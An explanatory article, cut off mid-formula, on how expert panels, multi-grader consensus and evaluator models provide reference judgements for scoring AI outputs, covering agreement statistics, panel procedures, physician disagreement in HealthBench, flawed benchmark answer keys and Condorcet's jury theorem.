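# How expert panels, multi-grader consensus and trained evaluator models supply a reference standard for scoring AI outputs

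## What is a reference judgement, and when is one needed?

A reference judgement is the verdict against which evaluators score an AI output when they cannot observe the correct verdict directly. Much of the work people now give AI systems needs one, because a legal memo, a diagnosis or a research plan has no answer key. Evaluators can ask experts for the verdict, combine the verdicts of several graders (people or models that judge an output), or have an AI model do the grading.

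If a law firm's AI assistant has answered 1,000 legal questions and the firm wants to know how many of the answers are good, somebody has to mark each one acceptable or not acceptable. Real evaluations are much like this. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen AI models on 413 research questions about US law, and the best model answered 42.9% of them fully correctly.

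A few of the firm's questions may need no judgement. For example, a clerk can find out which judge wrote a given opinion by looking at the opinion. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of commercial legal research tools, includes some test questions this simple. Another of its questions is whether employers in the Sixth Circuit, one of the US federal appeals regions, must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. A useful answer has to state the rule, rest on cases that still hold, and include every exception that would change the result. Two good answers might hardly share a sentence, so no key can list every acceptable version. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026) calls such answers open-text.

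Arithmetic is at the other extreme, because anyone can check a sum by redoing it. A computer program is nearly as easy to check if its tests cover everything the program should do, but often they don't. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark that scores AI-written code by running hidden tests on it, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests failed correct code because they required details that the task description never mentioned, while others checked too little and passed unfinished code. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, compares test results with human judgements on a related benchmark. It found that maintainers of three open-source projects would have refused roughly half of the test-passing changes written by AI models of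 2024 and 2025. Incomplete tests are therefore also a stand-in for the judgement of the people who maintain the code.

### Target, reference and score

The target judgement of an answer from the firm's assistant is the verdict that fully informed lawyers would reach after careful study. The firm does not have that verdict, but it can get a reference judgement, such as the majority view of three lawyers who each spent twenty minutes on the answer. If 690 of 1,000 reference judgements are "acceptable", the assistant scores 69%.

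Social scientists have worked with distinctions like these for decades, because they measure things that nobody can see, such as ideology or democracy. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) apply their framework to AI. It distinguishes a broad concept, an explicit definition of it, the measuring instrument, and the resulting measurements. For the firm, "acceptable" is the concept, while the instructions to the lawyers and the voting rule are parts of the instrument. Wallach and colleagues also warn that common use of labels does not mean they have passed any test of validity.

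An error in the reference carries over into the score. Suppose the three lawyers fail to notice that a later court overruled a key case, and they accept 20 answers they should have rejected. The assistant's score rises by two percentage points, and no later step in the calculation corrects this. If the lawyers also reject 20 good answers, the errors cancel out and the score is right, even though 40 verdicts are wrong. Those wrong verdicts do no harm if the firm only needs the overall score, but they matter a good deal if it uses the verdicts to decide which answers go to clients.

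Sometimes there may be no single correct label to approximate. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) makes this point about ambiguous items and about raters who disagree on principle. Both are common in law. Under German examination law, as Nagl describes it, an examiner must not mark a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong, even if it departs from the model solution. Drozdov and colleagues avoided the problem by including only questions with answers objective enough for attorneys to agree on, which excluded strategy, negotiation and client counselling. The firm could do the same, or it could define "acceptable" as "defensible", which is a different target and would probably give a higher score.

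### Where the reference comes from

Experts are the obvious source of reference judgements. A lawyer reads the answer, checks the authorities and decides, and the main drawback is the time this takes. Another source is a consensus, in which several people or models grade the same answer and a vote, an average, a statistical model or a discussion combines their verdicts into one. A third is an evaluator model, an AI model that grades outputs either on instructions alone or after training for the job. It can grade all 1,000 answers in the time a lawyer takes to grade the first few.

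Evaluations often combine these sources. For *Legal Research Bench*, practising attorneys wrote a rubric for each question, which lists yes-or-no criteria that a correct answer must meet. Each rubric has about nine criteria on average. Writing a question with its model answer and rubric took about four attorney-hours. An evaluator model, GPT-5.4, then applied the rubrics to the answers. To check the evaluator model, three attorneys graded 341 criteria, and Drozdov and colleagues compared the model's grades with the attorneys' majority. *PLawBench* (2026), a Chinese legal benchmark, also has experts write the rubrics and a model apply them, and Nagl finds that legal benchmarks have converged on this design since 2025.

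In a stack like that, the reference depends on what is being tested. GPT-5.4's verdicts are the reference for the thirteen models that answered the questions, and the attorneys' majority is the reference for GPT-5.4. A mistake in the rubric can cause errors in both references.

### Noise and bias

Noise is error that varies unpredictably between graders or occasions, while bias is error in the same direction each time. Suppose 700 of the firm's 1,000 answers are truly acceptable, and five lawyers each grade the whole set. They accept 690, 720, 705, 680 and 705 answers. Every count is wrong, but the average is exactly 700. Now suppose all five lawyers habitually trust any answer with plenty of citations, and they accept 740, 770, 755, 730 and 755. The average is 750, and adding a sixth lawyer with the same habit would not bring it down.

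Expert verdicts can be noisy. METR took 47 human-written code changes that software projects had already accepted and resubmitted them to current maintainers, who did not know where the changes came from. The maintainers accepted 68%. On average they rated the changes about 90% of the way to acceptable, so much of the disagreement seems to concern final details. Some of it may not be noise, because the changes were old and a project's standards may have tightened since, which would push every verdict towards rejection.

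Random mistakes cancel out in a count only if wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are about equally numerous, which randomness does not guarantee. A lawyer who gets one verdict in ten wrong at random rejects 70 of the 700 good answers and accepts 30 of the 300 bad ones, so she counts 660 good answers instead of 700. Averaging the counts of a hundred such lawyers would still give about 660, although having them vote on each answer before counting would help if their mistakes were independent. Because random errors in single verdicts can bias the score in this way, evaluators record wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately.

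### Sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity is the share of truly acceptable answers that a grader accepts. Specificity is the share of truly unacceptable answers that the grader rejects. A two-by-two table holds everything needed to work them out:

| | Truly acceptable | Truly unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 630 | 60 | 690 |
| Grader rejects | 70 | 240 | 310 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

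This grader's sensitivity is 630/700, or 90%, and the specificity is 240/300, or 80%. The resulting score, 69%, is very close to the true 70%, but only because the errors happen to offset each other at this mix of good and bad answers. Let the firm buy a better assistant, with 900 acceptable answers in 1,000, and have the same grader mark them. The grader accepts 810 of the good answers and 20 of the bad ones, so the score is 83%. A true gain of 20 points shows up as 14. In general,

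measured pass rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes evaluator models by the same two quantities and therefore treats their raw pass rate as a generally biased estimate of true accuracy.

In *Legal Research Bench*, attorneys passed 67.7% of the 341 criteria by majority. GPT-5.4 wrongly passed 5.6% of all the criteria, which is roughly one in six of those the attorneys had failed. It wrongly failed another 7.0% of all the criteria, so its sensitivity was about 90% and its specificity about 83%.

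Even these rates are calculated as if the attorneys' majority were always correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that if the human labels are imperfect, the measured rates describe agreement with the human annotator, and the annotator's errors carry over into any calibration of the model.

### Agreement beyond luck

Usually nobody can fill in the columns headed "truly". The firm has two graders' verdicts on the same answers and can only count how often they match, and the raw count is flattering. Imagine two graders who each accept 80% of the answers without reading them. Both accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the answers and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they agree 68% of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa takes the luck out:

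kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two graders with those acceptance rates agree on 85% of the answers, kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.17/0.32, or 0.53. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to understand in terms of disagreement. Here the graders disagree on 15% of the answers, compared with 32% expected by chance, so they have removed only about half of the chance disagreement.

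An agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often each grader used each verdict, because the same 85% can correspond to different values of kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Vanbelle and colleagues work through a case of two obstetricians who classified 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal and agreed on 17. One called 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, which puts chance agreement at 52% and kappa at 0.69. For *Hallucination-Free?*, a fourth labeller regraded 48 AI answers to legal questions, using three categories, and matched the earlier label on 85.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.77. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) puts kappa at only about 0.48 for an evaluator model with 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a widely used set of human preferences between chatbot answers. That 85% leaves out ties, however, so chance agreement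 may not explain the whole gap between the agreement rate and kappa.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of graders, to sets with missing verdicts and to ordered or numerical grades (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024, *K-Alpha Calculator*). By the usual convention, 0.80 is satisfactory and anything under 0.67 is poor. Like kappa, alpha does not separate systematic bias from random error, which *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* lists as a drawback.

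### Reliability and validity

Reliability means that repeating the measurement, with another grader or on another day, gives much the same result. Validity means that the result measures what it should. *The black box of AI assessment*, by Christodoulou and Wheadon, illustrates the difference with a ten-word spelling test. Any two markers will agree on a pupil's score, but the score is a poor measure of how well the pupil writes.

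The firm could make the same mistake. If it told its lawyers to accept any answer whose citations all link to real cases, they would agree almost perfectly, but they could all accept an answer that was legally wrong. *Hallucination-Free?* describes one such answer. It linked to a real case that was still good law, but relied on that case's account of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a decision the Supreme Court has since overturned.

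Better graders do not fix this kind of fault. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examines an experiment with teams of AI agents. The experiment was about false assertions, but the evaluator model's question covered any statement that clashed with the facts, so agents lost marks for reporting a teammate's error. Three capable evaluator models reproduced the mistake when their labels went through the original scoring. The mistake was more common under one experimental condition than another, so it biased the comparison.

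A single model's consistency is even weaker evidence. Norman and colleagues found two evaluator models that repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly, with a reliability above 0.95, but markedly favoured answers because of their position. A high correlation with experts is also inconclusive. Nagl notes that the correlation can be one even when every grade is three points too high, which doesn't affect a ranking but can change whether an answer passes.

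Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested validity more directly. They observe that a thermometer stuck on one reading is perfectly stable, so they checked whether seven evaluator models changed their verdicts when they should. They gave the models original and edited versions of scientific claims. Some edits changed only the wording, while others made the claim overreach its evidence, for instance by deleting a hedge, and human annotators confirmed the direction of the change. With the models set to a comparable level of stability, they correctly kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that called for a new one.

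## How do expert panels reach a reference judgement, and how far do experts agree?

An expert panel is a group of two or more people, all qualified in the subject, who judge the same items and combine their verdicts by a stated rule or by discussion. Medical researchers have used panels for decades, including for conditions such as dementia that no single test can settle. To measure a new test's accuracy, they ask several doctors to diagnose each patient from the file, then compare the test's results with the panel's diagnosis. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, reviewed 81 studies that used panels in a similar way. They counted 17 different ways of getting from the file to a final verdict, and 83% of the studies left out details needed to repeat the procedure.

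The law firm with 1,000 answers to mark faces the same choices. Research is of limited help because few studies have compared different ways of running a panel, and most advice rests on experience and reasoning about what could go wrong.

### Choosing experts and writing criteria

Most panels in the review were small. Of the studies that reported panel size, 46% used two members and 29% used three, which Bertens and colleagues think is low for a method used for difficult cases. They suggest an odd number of members if the panel will vote. It also helps if members have different backgrounds, because people with the same training tend to make the same mistakes. Handels, Wolfs and colleagues (2014), in *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies*, tested a panel procedure on 11 patients with suspected dementia and chose three clinicians who between them covered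 neurology, geriatrics and psychiatry.

Screening helps keep out people who are experts in name only. Many papers in the review called their panellists experts without giving a profession or years of experience. In *EuroExec*, by contrast, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) read CVs and interviewed each candidate before choosing 47 people to write the benchmark's questions and grade the answers. The benchmark has 413 business questions of the kind a European executive might face. Screening should also catch people who already know the case. One of the dementia experts recognised a patient from the clinic, and Handels and colleagues now advise against inviting anyone who has dealt with the patients. For the firm, that would mean excluding a lawyer who has already used one of the assistant's answers in a client's case.

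Written criteria keep experts judging the same thing. For EuroExec, the person who wrote each question also wrote a checklist of five to ten things a good answer must do. The dementia panel had no strict rules, and its members disagreed about what they were judging. Some of them always expected a patient to decline once they had identified a neurodegenerative disease. Handels and colleagues think a discussion beforehand might have helped. A pilot round can reveal such differences with little effort. The experts grade a few items from outside the sample, compare their judgements and correct the instructions. The instructions should then stay fixed, because a change halfway through would leave early and late answers graded under different standards.

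### Blinding and independent grading

Blinding means withholding information that could sway the graders. The main worry in medicine is incorporation bias, in which the panel sees the result of the test being evaluated. If the doctors rely on that result, their judgement will agree with the test partly because they used the test to reach it. Of the 53 studies in the review that reported on blinding, 32 withheld at least one result from the panel, usually that of the test being evaluated.

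Blinding can lead a panel to the wrong diagnosis, because it may withhold a result the doctors need. Two studies dealt with this by staged unblinding, in which the panel gave one diagnosis without the result and another after seeing it. *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of tests for an ear condition, used a more pragmatic compromise. Its panel saw the result of only one of the tests under study, which clinics already use routinely.

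Graders of AI outputs should not see the name of the model that wrote the answer, the other graders' verdicts, or any grade from an evaluator model. If the firm wants to check an evaluator model against its lawyers, the lawyers have to grade first. Otherwise the firm may be measuring how persuasive the evaluator model is.

In independent grading, each expert records a verdict before hearing anyone else's. This stops the first speaker from determining the group's answer, and it is the only point at which anyone can measure how far the experts really agree. Handels and colleagues had each clinician fill in a web form, then locked the answers. In the review, only 24 of the 81 studies reported starting this way, and 46 gave no information.

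Many panels then discuss only the items on which members differ. This saves a lot of time, but mistakes that every member makes go unexamined. If all three of the firm's lawyers miss that a later court overruled a case, they won't discuss that answer.

### Turning several verdicts into one

Voting is the quickest method, and it keeps panel members from persuading one another. But it ignores their reasons, so if one lawyer notices that an answer relies on an overruled case and the other two don't, the two will outvote the one who is right.

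Some studies bring in a third expert when the first two disagree. This adds little work because the first two agree on most items, but the verdict on the hardest items depends on one person. Ideally, the third expert doesn't know which grader gave which verdict, particularly if one of the first two is a senior colleague.

In a consensus meeting, the lawyer who found the overruled case can show it to the others, which a vote doesn't allow. Meetings were the most common method in the review, where 51 studies decided in a joint meeting and 17 combined individual verdicts. The danger is that some panel members will defer to others. Suppose three lawyers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote among them is right about 90% of the time. If two of them always defer to the third, the panel is right only 80% of the time, even though its members always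 agree.

Handels and colleagues used a facilitator to prevent this by letting everyone speak and continuing to ask for arguments. Average agreement on the reference diagnosis rose from 52% before the meeting to 94% after it. The experts' average confidence was 85% both times. One of the three experts thought the members had not contributed equally to the discussion, perhaps because one colleague had little clinical experience. Part of the rise in agreement came from a scoring rule that let a diagnosis of mixed Alzheimer's and vascular disease count as either disease to match a colleague's answer.

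The 94% therefore shows that the meeting produced agreement, but very little about whether it improved the diagnoses. Handels and colleagues cite earlier work on dementia in which a simple majority of individual verdicts was about as accurate as a forced consensus. If that holds elsewhere, many meetings are not worth the time, though one study of one disease isn't enough to establish this.

The Delphi procedure is meant to let experts exchange views without social pressure. Experts rate each item anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and rate again, for a planned number of rounds. *Recommendations for Medical and Mental Health Care in Assisted Living*, which used the method with 19 panellists, describes a nine-point scale as usual and 75% agreement as a common threshold for consensus. Some people may still drift towards the dominant view, because they can see what it is even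 if they don't know who holds it. Several rounds on each of 1,000 legal answers would also be very slow. The firm would probably do better to use Delphi once, to agree on the criteria, and then have its lawyers apply them separately.

Whichever method a panel uses, researchers should check that its final verdicts are repeatable. Agreement within a panel does not show this, because two panels could each reach a consensus and still contradict each other. *Eustachian tube dysfunction* split six experts into two panels of three and gave each panel about half the patients, with 20 patients going to both.

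### A worked case: tau2-bench

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, built a small reference standard from human judgements and documented nearly every step, including those that went badly. The outputs came from tau2-bench, which tests AI agents in customer service. An agent talks to a simulated customer of an airline or a shop, has to follow a written policy, and can change a database, such as by cancelling a booking. The benchmark's answer key records what the database should look like at the end. Im wanted a standard that did not depend on that key or on any evaluator model.

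Im drew 120 of 2,160 recorded conversations, or episodes, and gave each one three yes-or-no labels. Task correctness means the agent handled a legitimate request properly or refused an illegitimate one. Policy compliance means it followed the rules. Commitment correctness means it changed the database when it should have and otherwise left it alone. An agent that confirms a request properly but then applies it to the wrong item complies with the policy but fails on the other two, which a single overall label would hide.

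The two annotators were Im and a product manager at the same company. They practised on one episode from outside the sample, froze the guideline, and labelled all 120 episodes separately. Their packets contained the policy, the customer's situation, the conversation and the changes to the database, but not the model's name, the answer key or any automatic verdict. Before labelling began, a check showed that the software was cutting off some records in the packets, so Im fixed the fault and regenerated all the packets.

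| Label | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Task correctness | 84.2% | 0.69 |
| Commitment correctness | 75.0% | 0.48 |
| Policy compliance, first round | 65.0% | 0.32 |
| Policy compliance, second round | 74.2% | 0.31 |

Policy compliance was hard to agree on, although both annotators were reading the same policy. Im had planned for poor agreement by allowing one meeting to align the criteria. At that meeting, the annotators decided that an episode complies if its final state does, even if the agent made a mistake along the way and corrected it. They then relabelled policy compliance independently and agreed nine percentage points more often, but kappa did not improve. Under the looser rule, both annotators answered "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 49% to about 63%. Gwet's AC1, a similar statistic that is less sensitive to one verdict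 being much more common than the other, rose from 0.32 to 0.60. Whether agreement improved therefore depends on how chance is corrected for. The new rule also slightly changed what the annotators were measuring.

At this point the two annotators still disagreed on 80 labels across 62 of the 120 episodes. They settled these in an adjudication meeting, where they went back to the evidence and wrote down a reason for each decision. They could leave a label unresolved but never did. They also had to add a rule for customers who confirm a request and then end the conversation before the agent has acted, because the guideline had not covered this case. The rule affected seven episodes.

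More than a fifth of the 360 final labels thus come from a conversation between two colleagues, one of whom designed the study. Im's main defence is to repeat the analysis without those 80 labels. The conclusions about task and commitment correctness held, but the ranking of the automatic scorers on policy compliance changed, so Im draws no conclusion about it. Im also released the original labels, so anyone can count how often the final label matched Im's. A third annotator from outside the company would have been better still.

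The human labels were good enough to expose a serious fault in the study's main evaluator model, GPT-4.1-mini. It had passed all 11 episodes in which the annotators confirmed that the agent had made a change the policy forbade. The benchmark's own answer key matched the human label for task correctness in an estimated 82% of episodes, though some of the mismatches may be human mistakes.

### How far physicians agree

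HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, is large enough to investigate where disagreement comes from, whereas two annotators and 120 episodes are too few. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether an AI response met a particular criterion. A case is one response paired with one criterion, and 94% of the 29,511 cases had exactly two graders.

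The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of all verdicts were "met", two physicians would agree about 65% of the time by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is a little under 0.4.

Borgohain and Mariathas then asked how much of the variation in verdicts they could trace to the physician and how much to the criterion. Their model is

verdict = overall average + physician effect + criterion effect + remainder.

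Differences in physicians' general strictness accounted for 2.4% of the variance, and differences in how often responses met each criterion accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the individual case.

The 81.8% is the unexplained share of the variation in physicians' verdicts, not of their disagreement. It includes real differences between responses, as when both physicians see that one response meets a criterion and another doesn't. As a rough calculation, if two physicians disagree on 22% of cases, the variance within a case is half of that, or 0.11, out of a total variance of 0.18. Disagreement about the same response therefore makes up about three-fifths of all the variation, and a good part of the rest is real difference between responses. When Borgohain and Mariathas modelled disagreement itself, the criterion explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of it, depending on the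 measure.

Several obvious remedies therefore look weak. Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, and the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points, which confirmed that strict and lenient doctors are not the main problem. No two medical specialties differed reliably in how much disagreement they produced. Criteria that call for a value judgement led to more disagreement than factual ones, but the wording of the criteria explained only about 1% of the disagreement.

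Physicians disagreed most about middling responses and less about clearly good or clearly bad ones, so the fitted curve of disagreement against quality is an upside-down U. They split on 1.9% of cases when more than 94% of a response's verdicts were "met", and on 38.5% when fewer than half were "met". Some of this pattern is expected because quality was measured from the same verdicts, and a response can only have a middling score if its verdicts vary. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore recalculated each response's quality without the case in question. The pattern remained, but it explained only about 3% of the disagreement.

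Missing information had the clearest effect on disagreement. A separate group of physicians had tagged some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty in them. Where the user had left out relevant facts or phrased the question ambiguously, graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty, an odds ratio of 2.55. Where the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4% of cases, practically the same as with no uncertainty. Doctors can apparently agree on what makes a good response to an open medical question, perhaps because they agree that it should acknowledge the uncertainty.

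If a question about dismissal doesn't mention the state or the employee's contract, lawyers may make different assumptions about them, so the firm should check its questions before it blames its lawyers. Still, the uncertainty tags explained only 3.4% of the disagreement, and most of it remains unexplained.

### Is disagreement error or information?

Some of the unexplained disagreement may come from individual doctors being inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. When their first diagnosis was atypia, a borderline finding, they repeated it only 53% of the time. Nobody on HealthBench graded the same case twice, so we can't tell from its data whether a grade reflects a doctor's settled view or a passing one.

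This bears on an old argument about what a panel is for. On one view, disagreement is error that the panel should remove. A patient either has Alzheimer's disease or does not, so when two doctors give different answers, at least one is wrong, and votes, meetings and better instructions are ways to find out which. By the same reasoning, a doctor who contradicts their own diagnosis from last month on the same evidence was wrong on one of the two occasions.

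Others hold that disagreement carries information, which a majority label discards. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015) that annotators often differ because the material is ambiguous, the guidelines leave something open, or people legitimately see things differently. Barbara Plank (2022) treats variation in human labels as a property of the task. Aida Mostafazadeh Davani, Mark Díaz and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran (2022) showed that majority voting can erase real differences between annotators on subjective language tasks.

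Both are right about some of the firm's answers. Suppose its three lawyers split two to one on 200 of the 1,000 answers. In some cases one lawyer overlooked a filing deadline, and adjudication will correct the mistake. In others the courts are divided, and a competent lawyer could reach either verdict. If the panel must still choose one, the resulting label looks as certain as a unanimous one.

The two positions also lead to different predictions. If experts differ because they hold different standards, each expert should be fairly consistent over time, and each expert's standard should be learnable. If the differences are noise, experts should contradict themselves about as much as they contradict each other. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*. Nine experts had scored AI-written business proposals on six dimensions, such as technical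 validity and innovativeness. Lin and colleagues tried to get a small language model (LLaMA-3.1-8B) to reproduce each expert's scores, and they asked the experts to score some of the proposals again after about three months.

The repeat scores support the noise position. Only 37.5% stayed the same, while 25% fell by a point and 37.5% rose by a point. Lin and colleagues don't give the number of scores, and these percentages could come from as few as eight, so the evidence is weak. No score moved by more than one point, so an expert who shifts between 3 and 4 may still differ consistently from a colleague who gives 1.

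Attempts to imitate the experts at first seem to support the opposite conclusion. Without any examples, the model matched an expert's exact score 16% of the time on average. After training on a few of that expert's own scores, it matched 33%, so the scores contained a pattern it could learn. However, the model may have learned only that a particular expert often gives 3s, or how such proposals are generally scored. A better test would train the model on one expert's scores and compare its output with another's, but Lin and colleagues do not report one.

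The researchers asked the experts to write down their criteria, and added these to the information about each expert that they were editing into the model. Accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts and rose for only one. This result is awkward both for the view that expert disagreement carries information and for the view that it is noise. If the experts can't put their standards into words, it is hard to say what information their disagreement carries, but writing clearer criteria, the usual remedy for noise, may not work either. Accuracy may also have fallen because the experts wrote their criteria after scoring and were rationalising, or because the model was too small to make good use of them.

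Lin and colleagues favour legitimate diversity as the explanation, but their data seem to fit a mixture better, with real differences between experts and considerable inconsistency within each one. Having the same experts grade the same items twice would separate the two, by showing how much each expert's verdicts change compared with how much experts differ from one another. Until more evaluations do this, it is sensible to use whatever label the purpose requires and keep the individual verdicts as well, as Im did. Keeping them takes almost no effort, and nobody can recover them from a majority label.

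### When the experts' answer key is wrong

Experts can also agree, or never get round to disagreeing, and be wrong. Audits of two well-known benchmarks give some idea of how often.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions that experts wrote with fixed answers. In 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI research agents, checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using one of its agents and independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The benchmark's own paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), later added a check of this subject area that found 18% expert disagreement with the answers, or 25% under conditions closer to FutureHouse's. Even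 18% is high for an answer key, and the gap between the estimates shows that the audits also need a reference standard.

Hurried review was part of the problem. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full. The way the organisers selected questions probably mattered more. They wanted questions that the best AI models of the time got wrong, and this favoured questions with a mistaken official answer, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. If 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong answer in the key, and models correctly answer 80% of the sound questions and never match a wrong key, the filter keeps 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones. The filter alone raises the error rate from 5% to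 21%.

The same effect helps to explain OpenAI's results for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that human reviewers had screened before its release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company gave up on a benchmark it had helped to create. OpenAI audited the tasks that models often failed, 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected working code. That is at least 16% of the whole benchmark, since OpenAI didn't audit the rest. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months. If the faulty tests rejected all correct solutions, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the faulty tests would account for much of the gap between 80.9% and 100%. Models had also seen some of the tasks in training, which distorts scores in the opposite direction.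 Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on the research group's own runs of the benchmark, is now labelled "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but its other audit found many broken tasks there too.

These figures don't give a general error rate for expert-made standards, because people audit benchmarks that look suspicious, and OpenAI looked at the most suspicious part of one. But they suggest that experts should first check the items where several capable models agree on an answer that differs from the key. The firm could do this for its own rejected answers with little effort, but it should also check a random sample of the accepted ones. Otherwise it will find only the mistakes that count against the assistant.

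EuroExec also used this kind of filter. The experts who wrote its questions had to revise each question or its checklist until an AI model's answers met no more than 60% of the checklist, which took about 30 attempts on average. So much rewriting could easily produce checklists with odd demands. To check for this, Arnal and colleagues had human experts write answers to 33 of the questions and mixed these with the models' answers. Two other experts graded them without knowing which were which, and the human answers passed 92.4% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, passed on 56.9% of the full set. But the people who wrote the human answers had also written the questions and checklists, so they knew what the graders would be looking for. Answers from experts who had never seen the checklists would test them more fairly.

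### Bringing a panel back together

EuroExec also shows how hard it is to reuse an expert panel when a new model needs grading. An expert took about five hours to grade six long answers to one question, and two experts graded every question, so the whole benchmark took more than 4,000 hours. At that rate, grading a seventh model's answers would take almost 700 more hours. The experts also ranked the answers to each question from best to worst, so they would have to reread the old answers to rank a new one.

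The larger difficulty is finding the same experts again. They worked part-time for a monthly stipend and could leave at any time. Arnal and colleagues expect that, as they lose access to these experts, adding newer models will become infeasible without repeating the full study.

New experts would be a poor substitute, because the original ones did not agree very closely. When two of them graded the same answers, their scores had a correlation of only 0.29 on the general rubric and 0.52 on the more concrete checklist. The ranking of the models was much steadier than the individual grades. The ten harshest graders and the ten most lenient produced nearly the same order, except that the harsh group could hardly separate the top two models. The ranking was steadier because it averaged over hundreds of questions and because the same group of graders scored every model. If only a new panel graded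 a later model and it scored five points higher than Fable 5, nobody could tell whether the model was better or the panel was more lenient.

A partial solution is to give the two panels some of the same work, like the 20 patients who went to both panels in *Eustachian tube dysfunction*. The new experts would grade a sample of the old answers, unlabelled and mixed in with the new ones, and the difference between their grades and the original grades would show roughly how far the standard had moved. With a correlation of 0.29 between graders, the sample would have to be fairly large. If the firm expects to replace its assistant, it should prepare for this comparison by keeping the answers, the instructions and each lawyer's separate verdicts from the first round.

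## How much error does adding graders remove?

Adding graders removes only the mistakes they make separately. If nine lawyers each overlook a different exception, the other eight will outvote the one who is wrong on each exception. But if all nine rely on the same out-of-date textbook, the last eight opinions add nothing to the first. Real panels fall between these cases, and a few formulas show how much an extra grader helps.

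### Condorcet's jury theorem

The oldest result is a theorem about majority votes that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. Suppose every voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and the voters' mistakes are independent. Then a majority vote is more likely to be right in a larger group than in a smaller one (both of odd size, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

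Take three graders who are each right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78% of the time. The same sum for larger groups, and for graders who are right only 40% of the time, gives these figures:

| Graders | Majority right, if each is right 70% of the time | Majority right, if each is right 40% of the time |
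|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 9 | 90% | 27% |

If each grader is right less than half the time, every added pair of graders makes the majority verdict less likely to be correct. Few lawyers misjudge most answers, but many could misjudge most answers of one kind, such as fluent answers that rely on a recently overruled case.

The main difficulty with applying the theorem is that voters' mistakes may not be independent. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that voters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because they see the same evidence and had the same training. Grouping the questions by how misleading they are can restore independence within each group, but then the voters may be worse than a coin toss on the misleading ones. Suppose the firm's lawyers are each right 80% of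 the time on 800 straightforward answers and 30% of the time on 200 misleading ones. Each is right 70% of the time overall, as in the table, but a majority of three is right 76% of the time and a majority of nine 80%. Adding more lawyers hardly changes that, because a very large panel would get nearly all of the 800 right and nearly all of the 200 wrong.

The theorem also requires voters to be equally accurate. If an expert who is right 90% of the time votes with two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time. The firm would do better to ask the expert alone or give the expert's vote more weight.

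### The effective number of graders

Many graders give a score instead of a yes or no, and then the natural way to combine them is to average. Let each grader's error have variance s², and let r be the correlation between two graders' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. The variance of the sum of k errors contains s² once for each grader, and rs² once for each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of graders. Dividing by k² gives

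variance of the average = s²(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

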